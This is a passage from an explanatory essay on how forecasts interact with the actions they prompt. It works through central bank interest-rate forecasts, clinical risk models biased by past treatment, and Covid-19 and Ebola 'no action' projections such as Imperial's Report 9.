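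Financial markets present the same difficulty. A post on the economics website Econlib points out that share prices signal a policy mistake only to the extent that traders expect it to go uncorrected. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, called the wider problem a "hall of mirrors". Clarida (2020), in *Financial markets and monetary policy*, describes it as a harmful and possibly destabilising interaction between market prices and the central bank's reactions to them. The Federal Reserve's *Hall of Mirrors* (2020), panel remarks from the same conference, warns that officials who try too hard to meet market expectations make asset prices less informative. If traders expect a quarter-point rise in interest rates because they think the bank wants one, and the bank then raises its rate because traders expect it, neither learns anything about inflation.

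### Forecasts that hold the interest rate constant

A central bank can make a no-action forecast of its own by working out what inflation would be if it left its interest rate unchanged. Suppose this forecast is 3 per cent, the target is 2 per cent, and each point on the interest rate takes half a point off inflation. Then

inflation = 3 − 0.5 × (rise in the interest rate),

and the bank should raise its rate by two points. Inflation comes out at 2 per cent, a point below the forecast, because the forecast did its job. An accurate forecast of 2 per cent would not have told the bank how far to raise the rate.

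Besides the constant-rate forecast, the bank needs to know how much a rise in the interest rate would lower inflation, and for that it needs the kind of model that Bernanke and Woodford recommend. If each one-point rise lowers inflation by only a quarter of a point, the correct rise is four points, and a rise of two points leaves inflation at 2.5 per cent.

A more awkward problem is that few people believe the rate will stay constant. Suppose half of the effect of a rise comes through long-term borrowing costs, which go up as soon as people expect it. If everyone expects a rise of two points, those costs have already taken half a point off future inflation. A forecaster who uses today's borrowing costs and holds the bank's own rate constant will forecast inflation of 2.5 per cent instead of 3. The bank then raises its rate by only one point. Once people see this, long-term costs fall to match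 the smaller rise, and inflation is 2.5 per cent instead of 2. As with the weak bank's share price, the expected response has hidden part of the problem. To get a true no-action forecast, the forecaster would have to work out what borrowing costs would be if nobody expected a rise.

The assumption also becomes harder to defend the further ahead the forecast extends. If the interest rate is 4 per cent and inflation is 2 per cent, borrowers pay a real rate of 2 per cent. If inflation rises to 3 per cent and the bank does not respond, the real rate falls to 1 per cent, which encourages spending and pushes inflation higher still. A forecast for several years ahead may therefore mainly describe the results of inaction that the bank would never allow.

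Outsiders, such as a family choosing a mortgage or a union negotiating pay, have a different complaint. They want to know what inflation and interest rates will actually be, and a forecast that ignores the bank's response predicts neither. They also find it hard to judge the bank's forecasting. If the bank forecasts inflation of 3 per cent and it turns out to be 2, the forecast could have been bad, or it could have been good and followed by a good decision.

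These are reasons to base a forecast on the interest rates the bank intends to set. In *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, Woodford names the central banks of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand as the clearest cases of policy organised around such projections. In a paper on improving the practice, Woodford treats the choice of assumption about future policy as still needing attention.

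If the bank bases its forecast on the rates it intends to set, it looks for a plan under which the forecast meets the target. In the example, it would publish a planned rise of two points and a forecast of 2 per cent. This forecast is self-consistent, and it will be close to 2 per cent whatever the size of the surge in spending, because the bank plans a larger rise for a larger surge. Someone who knows that each point of the rise lowers inflation by half a point can add that effect back to get the constant-rate forecast of 3 per cent, much as the supervisor subtracts the expected help from a share price.

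## A patient's risk without treatment

Like an inflation forecast that allows for the central bank's response, a computer's estimate of a patient's risk often allows for treatment, because it is based on the records of other doctors' patients, some of whom received treatment. A doctor who reads the estimate may not know how many did or how much it helped.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

A research project in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Using patient records, one of its computer programs derived the surprising rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care,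 which worked so well that their death rate was below average. A later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and so reach a doctor earlier.

Suppose that a patient with asthma has a 25 per cent risk of dying if he stays at home and an 8 per cent risk in intensive care. A model trained on the records forecasts 8 per cent for him, which is below the average of 11 per cent for other patients. The forecast is correct for the erasure world, where doctors who have seen no forecast notice his asthma and send him to intensive care. But the hospital is deciding whether to admit him, so it needs his risk in the no-action world, where he stays at home. If it takes 8 per cent to mean that he is safe there and doesn't admit him, his risk rises to 25 per cent.

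The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Given one random patient who died and one who survived, a network assigned the higher risk to the one who died 86 per cent of the time on one set of records, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. This figure, called the AUC, measures *discrimination*, a model's ability to tell the two kinds of patient apart. The team nevertheless chose logistic regression. It contained the same mistake about asthma, but anyone could see and change the weight it gave to asthma. The networks might have contained similar mistakes that nobody could find. For example, if doctors treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, a network might treat pregnancy as protective.

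Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model that people could still inspect, using 14,199 of the project's patients, of whom about 11 per cent had died. It made the same mistake about asthma. It also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. They suggest either deleting asthma from the model or editing the model so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting asthma would give the patient in the example a forecast of about 11 per cent, still less than half his risk at home. Editing the model requires somebody to supply the right number for asthma, and the records contain little evidence of that number if hardly any patients with asthma stayed at home.

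### Four answers about one patient

The word "risk" is ambiguous when patients may start treatment after the forecast. van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, distinguish four meanings and illustrate them with 2,045 Dutch patients who began dialysis between 1997 and 2007. During the study, 749 of them received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, the ten-year figures are:

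| Event within ten years | Probability |
|---|---|
| Death, if nobody received a transplant | 59–62% |
| Death, with transplants as available as in recent years | 43% |
| Death before receiving a transplant | 34% |
| Death or a transplant, whichever comes first | 95% |

The first row is the *risk without treatment*, here without a transplant. van Geloven and colleagues write it as

P(*T*^(*v* = ∞) ≤ *t* | *X*).

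A patient dies at time *T* and starts treatment at time *v*, with *v* = ∞ if he never starts. His doctor uses *X*, what she knows about him at the outset, to forecast his risk of dying within a time *t* if he is never treated. Epidemiologists make similar projections for whole populations.

The second row is a forecast of the erasure world, because it assumes that doctors will go on treating patients as they did before anybody had the forecast. Most medical prediction models produce such figures. *From algorithms to action* describes their assumption as "we will keep making the same treatment decisions as we always did". The patient may well prefer this figure if he wants to know whether he is likely to be alive in ten years. A surgeon deciding whether to give him a transplant needs the first figure and the patient's risk after the operation.

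People can easily mistake a patient's predicted risk for their risk without treatment. QRISK3 estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Its developers excluded people who were already taking statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, but ignored whether the others started taking them later. If statins work, its estimates are lower than the risk without them. Doctors who read the estimates as untreated risks may therefore prescribe statins to too few patients.

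### Estimating the risk from treated patients

The obvious estimate of the risk without treatment, the death rate among untreated patients, is too low if doctors treat the sickest patients first. Suppose a hospital has 100 severe cases and 100 mild ones, with untreated risks of death of 40 and 10 per cent. If it treated nobody, 50 of the 200 would die, or 25 per cent. Instead, it treats 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. Of the 100 patients it leaves untreated, 16 die, so the estimate is 16 per cent.

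One remedy is to give more weight to the kinds of patient who rarely go untreated. Only one severe case in five went untreated, so each of those patients counts as five people. Four mild cases in five went untreated, so each counts as 1.25 people:

| | Untreated patients | Deaths among them | Weight | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Mild | 80 | 8 | 1.25 | 10 |

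The weighted total is 50 deaths among 200 people, which is the correct 25 per cent.

The method depends on three assumptions. *Exchangeability* means the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' prospects. If doctors also treated patients who looked frail, and nobody wrote that down, the untreated patients would be healthier than the weights allow for. *Positivity* means some patients of every kind went untreated. If the hospital had treated all 100 severe cases, no weighting of the untreated patients could have represented them. The pneumonia records had a similar gap for patients with asthma. *Consistency* means a patient's untreated risk would be the same in the imagined world as in the real one. This assumption fails if people take better care of themselves when they know that no treatment exists.

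Exchangeability is often the hardest assumption to defend, because doctors keep adjusting their decisions as patients get better or worse. The weights then have to change over time too. In the dialysis study, van Geloven and colleagues used patients' other illnesses, weight for height and blood calcium, measured every six months, to estimate who was likely to receive a transplant. They tried four methods, with and without these weights, and the risk estimates ranged only from 59 to 62 per cent. Despite this agreement, all four estimates would be too high if surgeons chose healthier patients for reasons missing from the data, because the patients left on dialysis would then be sicker than average.

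Another approach keeps the treated patients in the data and removes the effect of their treatment. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, support taking the size of this effect from clinical trials. Suppose that 17.5 per cent of a group have a heart attack, that half of them (no more or less at risk than the others) started a drug immediately after the forecast, and that trials show the drug cuts risk by a quarter. Then

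17.5 = untreated risk × (1 − ½ × ¼),

which gives an untreated risk of 20 per cent.

van Geloven and colleagues say that forecasts under usual practice cannot inform the decision to start treatment. That is right if the doctor takes them at face value. But if she knows how many patients usually start the treatment and how well it works, she can recover the untreated risk, just as the investor who knew how the public reacted could correct an oracle's profit forecasts. Doctors often lack this information. For the patients with asthma, it would have meant a trial that kept some of them out of intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues note that randomising care in this way is usually unethical.

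### When treatment is worth its side effects

Suppose that, without treatment, one patient has a 20 per cent risk of a heart attack and another has a 4 per cent risk. A drug cuts each risk by a quarter, but its side effects are as bad for either patient as an extra 2 percentage points of heart attack risk.

| | Untreated risk | Treated risk | Reduction | Reduction minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
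| First patient | 20% | 15% | 5 points | +3 points |
| Second patient | 4% | 3% | 1 point | −1 point |

The doctor should treat only the first patient. More generally, she should treat whenever

untreated risk × proportion of the risk removed > harm,

which here means an untreated risk above 8 per cent. As long as the drug removes the same proportion of everybody's risk, untreated risk is all she needs to know about a patient.

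A risk estimate that reflects other patients' treatment can lead a doctor to the wrong choice. If half of all similar patients take the drug, a patient whose untreated risk is 9 per cent will get a forecast of about 7.9 per cent. If the doctor treats only patients whose risk is above 8 per cent, she will leave him untreated, although the drug would do him slightly more good than harm.

Now suppose that the drug removes only a twentieth of the first patient's risk, perhaps because his body processes it differently. His risk falls from 20 to 19 per cent, which is not worth 2 points of harm, so he should go without the drug even though his untreated risk has not changed. If the drug also removed three-quarters of the second patient's risk, that patient would gain 3 points and should be treated instead. The choice therefore depends on both the untreated risk and the effect of treatment.

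### High risk or high benefit

Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023), in *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach in blood pressure management*, compared treating people at high risk with treating those whom treatment would help most. They combined two trials, one of people with diabetes and one of people without. Both trials had randomly assigned participants to an intensive target for systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) of below 120 or a standard target of below 140. Around nine in ten participants were already taking blood pressure drugs, so the no-action case here is ordinary treatment.

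Of the 10,672 participants analysed, 7.7 per cent of those with the intensive target had a heart attack, stroke or similar event within three years, against 9.3 per cent of those with the standard target. Inoue and colleagues then used a *causal forest*, here an average of 2,000 decision trees that group people by characteristics such as age, weight and cholesterol. An ordinary prediction model estimates how likely each person is to have an event. A causal forest estimates how much the treatment changes that likelihood. They compared four ways of choosing whom to treat intensively:

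| People treated | Number | Events prevented per 100 treated |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated benefit above zero | 8,563 | 9.4 |
| Systolic pressure of 130 or more | 7,943 | 1.7 |
| Ten-year risk of 20% or more (Framingham score) | 6,167 | 2.2 |
| Ten-year risk of 10% or more (a newer US score) | 8,917 | 1.9 |

By these figures, doctors would have to treat 11 people to prevent one event if they chose patients by estimated benefit, and 61 if they chose them by blood pressure. In *The High-benefit Approach*, Inoue (2025) cites the result as evidence for a new strategy in medicine.

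The 9.4 figure is hard to reconcile with the trials' totals. Intensive treatment prevented only about 1.6 events per 100 people overall. If it prevented 9.4 per 100 in the four-fifths of participants with an estimated benefit, it must have caused about 30 per 100 in the remaining fifth to bring the average down to 1.6. That fifth would account for at least three-quarters of all events under intensive treatment. Such a large harm from a lower blood pressure target is implausible. The forest may have picked up chance patterns, although Inoue and colleagues estimated each person's benefit with trees built from other participants, which should have limited this. One of their checks suggests that benefits vary between people only about half as much as the forest predicted. They found similar results for 14,575 adults from a national health survey, but this is not an independent test because they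 calculated those results by reweighting the same trial data.

The other rows of the table don't depend on the forest's selection. Choosing people by blood pressure prevented 1.7 events per 100 treated, hardly more than the 1.6 from treating everybody, so high blood pressure was a poor guide to who would gain from a lower target. Choosing them by a risk score did slightly better, but the margins of error are wide. If intensive treatment had side effects worth 2 percentage points, as in the example of the two patients, treating everyone with a reading of 130 or more would do more harm than good.

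Inoue's review gives other cases where risk and benefit diverge. In studies of British and Japanese volunteers, the people with the highest genetic risk of heart disease and diabetes were mostly not those for whom obesity and smoking made the most difference. When Oregon gave low-income residents public health insurance, average blood pressure did not clearly improve, but a later analysis with a causal forest found an improvement among people who had previously spent little or nothing on healthcare. When the data do not come from a randomised trial, causal forests need assumptions like those behind the weighting method.

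### An accurate model that harms patients

A model can predict well and still lead doctors to treat the wrong people. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients to relieve their symptoms. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those likely to survive for longest, and trains a model on its past patients to predict who will survive six months. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer on average, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Some invented survival rates show what happens next:

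| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival with radiotherapy | 60% | 40% |
| Six-month survival without it | 60% | 20% |

The model forecasts six-month survival of 60 per cent for patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 per cent for those with fast-growing tumours. These figures reflect survival with radiotherapy, which all the past patients had. The centre therefore stops treating fast-growing tumours, and survival among those patients falls to 20 per cent. If there are 100 patients in each group, 20 more die within six months, while the 100 with slow-growing tumours still suffer side effects for no gain in survival. But the model now appears to work better, because the wider gap in survival between the groups raises its AUC from 0.60 to 0.71.

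A forecast of survival without treatment would not have prevented this. The forecasts would have been 60 and 20 per cent, so the centre would have ranked the patients in the same order. Its mistake was to assume that the patients with the best prospects had the most to gain from radiotherapy.

Although the case is hypothetical, doctors do use forecasts this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to help them avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that using a harmful model could raise its AUC by more than 0.1, even when treatment effects were moderate.

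The opposite can also happen. Suppose a clinic that has never used the heart drug starts giving it to patients with an untreated risk of 20 per cent, but not to those with a risk of 4 per cent. Treatment lowers the higher risk to 15 per cent, and if the two groups are equally large, the model's AUC falls from 0.69 to 0.66. Anyone who judged the model by its discrimination might withdraw it, even though the AUC fell because the high-risk patients benefited from treatment.

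Checking calibration, meaning whether forecasts match outcomes on average, would reveal a change in both cases. Survival among patients with fast-growing tumours was 20 per cent instead of the forecast 40, and the heart patients' risk was 15 per cent instead of 20. But the check alone would not show which change was harmful and which was helpful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting with two kinds of patient, that a model can be calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if treatment stays the same or changes where it has no effect on the outcome. They conclude that a model that stays calibrated in this way is useless for decisions. Similarly, the finance director's whole gain came from the forecast that proved false.

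Their conclusion is too strong if anything besides the predicted outcome matters. Suppose the cancer centre used the same model the other way round and treated only patients with fast-growing tumours. Survival would stay at 60 and 40 per cent, as forecast, and 100 patients would avoid pointless side effects.

The most direct test is to give the model to a randomly chosen group of doctors and compare their patients with those of doctors who don't have it. Doctors without the model work in the erasure world, so the comparison measures how patients are affected when their doctors read the forecasts. In the radiotherapy example, average six-month survival would be 50 per cent without the model and 40 per cent with it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials of this kind, and say that American and European drug regulators focus too much on predictive performance in their plans for monitoring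 medical AI.

### Predicting the outcome of each treatment

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend developing models with methods that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment, or that estimate the effect of treatment directly. A doctor who knows a patient's predicted risk both with and without treatment has an action-conditional forecast, and can subtract one risk from the other to estimate the effect of treatment.

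The subtraction is valid only if the model has separated the effect of treatment from the reasons doctors gave it, as *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* (2025) warns. In the hospital with 100 severe and 100 mild cases, suppose treatment cuts every patient's risk of death by a quarter. About 25 per cent of the treated patients die, against 16 per cent of the untreated, because most of the treated patients were severe cases. A model given only who had received treatment would forecast both figures accurately, and a doctor who compared them would wrongly conclude that treatment raises the risk of death.

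Researchers disagree about how far this undermines ordinary prediction models. In psychiatry, Krishnadas and co-authors wrote that any model that ignores causes "may be futile at best and actively harmful at worse". Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, welcome the new work on predicting risk under hypothetical treatments but call this conclusion overstated, because ordinary models are meant to predict how likely an outcome is. The radiotherapy case supports Krishnadas and co-authors when doctors use the forecast to decide whom to treat, but many other decisions don't change treatment. For example, a clinic deciding how many dialysis machines to buy should use a forecast that includes the usual number of transplants, because a forecast that assumed no transplants would lead it to buy too many.

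## Epidemic projections that assume nobody acts

A government deciding whether to close schools in an epidemic needs to know how many people would die if it did nothing, and how far each measure would reduce that number. But even without government measures, an epidemic slows down when frightened people meet fewer others. Anyone who projects an epidemic without action therefore has to specify whether only the government does nothing or the public also carries on as usual.

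The best-known projection of this kind comes from *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020. *Report 9* projected about 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody acted against the virus.

### How the model reached 510,000 deaths

The team adapted a simulation that it had built for pandemic influenza. A computer gives each simulated person a household and, where appropriate, a school or workplace. People infect one another at home, at school or work, and in the wider community, with about a third of transmission in each. The main estimates for the new virus came from early data, mostly from China:

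- While nobody is immune, each infected person infects 2.4 others on average. Epidemiologists call this number R₀.
- Of those infected, 0.9 per cent die, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 1.4 per cent.
- Hospitals have to admit 4.4 per cent of those infected, and 30 per cent of those admitted need critical care.

R₀ largely determines how many people catch the virus. In the simplest textbook model, where everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else, the share *z* who are ever infected satisfies

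*z* = 1 − e^(−R₀*z*).

With an R₀ of 2.4, *z* is 88 per cent. The Imperial simulation gave 81 per cent, probably because its simulated people keep meeting the same relatives and colleagues, some of whom already have the virus. If 81 per cent of Great Britain's roughly 65 million people catch the virus and 0.9 per cent of those infected die, the death toll is about 470,000, close to the result of the full simulation.

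The total is not very sensitive to R₀: it is 410,000 deaths if R₀ is 2.0 and 550,000 if R₀ is 2.6. The fatality rate matters more because deaths rise in proportion to it, and its plausible range gives about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths. None of these figures includes extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals, although the projected demand for critical care beds peaked at more than 30 times the supply.

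Ferguson and colleagues also projected what would happen under various measures, so they supplied an action-conditional forecast as well:

| Measures | Deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| None | 510,000 |
| Case isolation, household quarantine, and distancing for people over 70, for three to four months | about 250,000 |
| Case isolation, household quarantine, and distancing for everyone, over two years | 87,000 |
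| The same, with schools and universities closed | 13,000 |

In the last two rows, distancing and closures start whenever critical care units diagnose more than 100 new cases in a week, and stop when that number falls by three-quarters. The 250,000 row shows *mitigation*, which slows the epidemic but lets it run its course. *Suppression* aims to make each infected person infect fewer than one other on average, so the epidemic shrinks.

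Some of these results would be hard to guess from the 510,000 alone. For example, the mitigation package cuts deaths by half, but adding school closures to it reduces that cut to about 30 per cent. The closures prevent many infections while they last, so more people are still susceptible when schools reopen, and a second wave follows.

### What the government already knew

The UK government introduced advisory restrictions on the day *Report 9* appeared and a mandatory lockdown a week later, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. Officials had already seen most of the report's content, so the timing alone doesn't show that its projection changed the government's mind. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, says that on 3 March SAGE, the committee of scientists that advises the government in emergencies, considered projections of deaths and hospital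 demand from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. The two teams had worked independently and reached similar conclusions. Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry, concludes in its *Module 2 Report* that all four UK governments already knew of a worst case in which up to 80 per cent of people caught the virus.

Officials who knew the numbers did not necessarily believe them. On 10 March Ferguson asked officials from the Prime Minister's office whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. He emailed one of them later that day, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) heard that he was extremely keen for the Prime Minister to see the modelling. At a tense SAGE meeting on 13 March, he asked the health service's representatives whether hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation scenarios, and they said no. His team finished *Report 9* two days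 later.

The projection for mitigation probably influenced the decision more than the projection of 510,000 deaths if nobody acted. The government was planning mitigation, and nobody on the committee was recommending that it do nothing. The projection that 250,000 people would still die under mitigation, and that patients would need at least eight times the available critical care beds, was a reason to change the plan. In the email of 10 March, Ferguson warned that the worst outcome would be to choose mitigation, find its consequences unacceptable and have to change policy in the middle of a crisis.

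### Three worlds without action

People who argue about the 510,000 deaths often confuse three different worlds:

- In the erasure world, nobody reads the projection. Ministers still see the other modelling, the reports from Italian hospitals and their own hospitals' figures. They might well have ordered a lockdown anyway, perhaps a little later.
- In the government's no-action world, officials impose no measures, but people who hear about the deaths can still stay at home.
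- In a world of unchanged behaviour, people go on meeting as usual while thousands die every day.

*Report 9* projects 510,000 deaths in the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour", and describes such spontaneous changes as highly likely. But its graphs and tables label this scenario "Do nothing", which a minister could easily read as what would happen if the government did nothing.

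People would have changed their behaviour whatever the government decided. Modellers assume they wouldn't partly to avoid having to predict how people will react out of fear. Ferguson describes adding people's own responses to models as an important but difficult research priority.

### How much people would have done anyway

Goolsbee's *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* used data on visits to American businesses in spring 2020 to separate the effect of stay-at-home orders from that of people's own choices. It compared similar businesses in the same area but on different sides of a boundary, where only one side had an order. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and the orders explained only 7 of those points. Visits began to fall before the orders, and fell further where more people were dying. When states repealed their orders, only a modest number of customers returned.

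Some of the other 53 points also depended on government, because customers on both sides of a boundary heard the same national warnings and the comparison removes any effect common to both. Shop visits also do not measure infections, many of which happen at home. Still, the result makes unchanged behaviour look very unlikely.

To see how much such caution could matter, put a lower R₀ into the textbook equation and scale the results so that unchanged behaviour still gives 510,000 deaths:

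| Lasting reduction in transmission | Share infected | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 510,000 |
| 25% | 73% | 425,000 |
| 40% | 54% | 315,000 |
| 50% | 31% | 180,000 |

The reduction has to last for the whole epidemic, but people who stay at home out of fear while deaths are rising may go out again when deaths fall.

Steven Riley, a colleague of Ferguson's, had tried to allow for people's reactions before *Report 9* came out. According to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), his first version projected 464,000 UK deaths without any interventions, and 339,000 if spontaneous caution and some official measures together cut transmission by a quarter. In a later version, Riley suggested that fear would slow the epidemic without ending it, so that it would last up to 18 months and kill between 400,000 and 1.7 million people, many of them because hospitals could not treat them.

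Ferguson doubted that fear would prolong an epidemic so much, and cited Bulgaria as evidence. Bulgaria locked down early in spring 2020 and had few deaths before November. By autumn it had lifted most of its measures, and excess deaths in November and December equalled 0.25 per cent of the population. Another 0.2 per cent died between March and May 2021. The total for the two periods was 0.45 per cent, which would be about 290,000 deaths in Great Britain, compared with 0.78 per cent in the Imperial projection.

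Bulgaria is an imperfect guide to Britain. Its hospitals and age structure differ from Britain's, it kept some measures, and a more transmissible variant caused its second wave. But together with Riley's first version and the textbook equation, it suggests that Britain without government measures might have had between 300,000 and 425,000 deaths. The number could have been higher if hospitals had been overwhelmed, or lower if people had stayed cautious for longer.

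### Who gets the credit

The number of lives a policy appears to have saved depends on the counterfactual it is compared with. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) subtracts recorded deaths from the half million projected in *Report 9* and gets about 300,000 lives potentially saved. The projection assumes unchanged behaviour, so the 300,000 includes people saved by their own caution. Suppose that 200,000 people died and that 350,000 would have died without government measures. The measures then saved 150,000 lives, and the cost per life saved was twice what the 300,000 figure implies.

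The effects of government measures and voluntary caution can't be cleanly separated, because lockdowns reduce deaths and people are less cautious when fewer are dying. A lockdown therefore replaces some of the caution that would otherwise have saved lives. The benefit of a measure depends on what people would have done without it, so a projection of what happens if the government does nothing has to model their behaviour.

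A similar confusion affected a much-quoted figure from the UK inquiry, whose November 2025 summary stated that modelling had "established" that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. The Office for Statistics Regulation, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026), confirmed with Ferguson that the modelling had also moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the 23,000 was the combined effect of both changes. Connah, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, replied for the inquiry that "established" had been too definitive. He added that the underlying academic paper had not made clear how it treated the voluntary measures, and that the inquiry's conclusion rested on all its evidence and still stood.

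The same figures allow a rough estimate of how many lives *Report 9* may have saved. If 23,000 is 48 per cent of first-wave deaths in England, the total was about 48,000. Suppose that without the report both sets of measures would have come a week later, and that a week's delay raises deaths by the same factor by which a week's advance lowers them. Deaths would then have been about 92,000, so the report would have saved about 44,000 lives in England. If ministers would have acted on the same days anyway, it saved none. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, but both are far below 510,000.

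### Deaths that did not happen

Ferguson and colleagues projected 510,000 deaths if nobody acted. In the same paper they recommended suppression, which they expected to prevent most of those deaths. Some critics say the projection was wrong because half a million people did not die, but that would only refute a forecast of what would actually happen. A government that acts on such a projection prevents the outcome it describes, like the factory owner who repairs the wiring after a forecast of fire.

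The projections for suppression are a fairer comparison with what happened. With an R₀ of 2.4 and all four measures in place, they ranged from 8,700 to 39,000 deaths in Great Britain over two years, depending on how early distancing and closures began. England alone passed the top of that range in the first wave, under a lockdown that was in some ways stricter. The model may have been too optimistic, or the epidemic may have been further advanced than official surveillance showed, as Ferguson suspected at the time. Finding out would require rerunning the model with the measures and dates that Britain actually used. In *CovidSim Report 9*, Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon released files for reproducing the tables, and the release has a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme for checking that published code gives the published results. The model's assumptions need separate tests.

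Nobody can observe how many people would have died without action, so if fewer die than projected, the projection's defenders can always credit the measures, whether the projection was half a million or five million. This raises the opposite worry, that a no-action projection can never be wrong, but people can check the estimates behind it.

The fatality rate is the easiest to check, since it can be measured in an epidemic of any size. According to Ferguson, later studies put it at about 1 per cent in Britain's first wave, close to the 0.9 per cent in *Report 9*. If they had found 0.1 per cent, the projection would have dropped to about 57,000 deaths, and it would have been clear, despite the lockdown, that the original was badly wrong. Ferguson also reports that the assumption of lasting immunity after infection largely held until the Omicron variant arrived in late 2021.

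*Report 9*'s projection that 81 per cent of people would be infected is much harder to check. Wood and colleagues criticise epidemic models that neglect differences between individuals. If the people with the most contacts catch the virus first, those who remain spread it less, and the epidemic ends with fewer people infected. Measuring the share directly would require a country where behaviour stayed the same throughout. Deaths in places that did less to limit the spread, such as Bulgaria, can still show whether the projected death toll is of the right order. The share of Bulgaria's population that died in its two waves was more than half the share that *Report 9* projected for Great Britain, which would be surprising if the projection were ten times too high.

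### Scenarios that came close to what happened

Another test is to make projections for many scenarios and score those whose assumptions turn out to be nearly true. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which asks several teams to project the same scenarios months ahead, has made this possible on a large scale. Most of its rounds combined two uncertainties, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant, to give four scenarios. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed the 14 rounds that the Hub published between February 2021 and November 2022.

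A projection can be wrong because its scenario did not occur or because the models were wrong about what would follow from it. Howerton and colleagues first compared the scenarios' assumptions with later data. In 14 of the 19 cases they could check, the true value mostly lay between the high and low assumptions. But in half the rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. They then excluded the weeks after such a variant became dominant and scored only the projections for the scenarios closest to reality in the remaining weeks. These made up only 31 per cent of the combinations of scenario and week.

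| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes within the Hub's 95% range | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Outcomes within a typical single team's 95% range | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Error compared with assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Error compared with forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The Hub's projection combines those of the teams. Its 95 per cent ranges contained the outcome less than 95 per cent of the time, so it was overconfident, and single teams were far more so. The error score in the last two rows penalises wide ranges as well as misses, and a number below 1 means the Hub did better. The Hub did clearly better than the assumption that the epidemic would stay at its current level. It did worse than the four-week forecasts, but those could use more recent data for most of the period.

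The Hub was poor at predicting changes of direction. Its central projection was right 43 per cent of the time about whether numbers would rise, fall or stay level, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. It correctly projected only 24 per cent of the rises, which hospitals most need to know about.

Its worst errors came with the Delta variant in 2021, even though Delta's transmissibility fell within the range the scenarios assumed. Vaccine protection faded faster than the teams expected, and people had relaxed during a quiet early summer. The projections for the first Omicron wave were much more accurate. Howerton and colleagues also found that the scenarios closest to reality gave the best projections in only 24 of 42 comparisons, so a model's success sometimes came from errors that canceled out.

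These scores are limited evidence of how accurate a no-action projection is. Howerton and colleagues lacked the data to check the scenarios about government restrictions. They also scored only scenarios that resembled what happened, which rules out a scenario of unchanged behaviour in a country that locked down. A model that does well in familiar conditions may fail when patients need 30 times the available critical care beds. An official deciding on a vaccination programme needs to know the difference between a scenario with the programme and one without it, but at most one of the two can occur. The evaluation did not test how accurately the Hub predicted such differences.

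### Ebola in 2014

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by late January 2015 if the disease kept spreading as it had until August. The West African outbreak had reached 10,141 reported cases by 25 October, according to *What Factors Might Have Led to the Emergence of Ebola*, and ended with fewer than 30,000.

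*Ebola in West Africa*, an account of the CDC's role, credits the model with increasing the speed and scale of the international response. Besides the worst case, the model projected what would happen if the response started on different dates, and each month of delay roughly tripled the number of cases at the peak. The worst case showed that a large response was necessary, and the comparison of starting dates was the better guide to how quickly it had to arrive.

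CDC researchers later used the same model to estimate the effect of the response. In *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, they fitted it to Liberia's recorded cases and estimated that a fifth of patients had been in treatment units during the autumn. They then calculated how many more people would have caught the disease if those patients had been at home without effective isolation. The accuracy of this result depends on the model, so it cannot be used to test the original projection.

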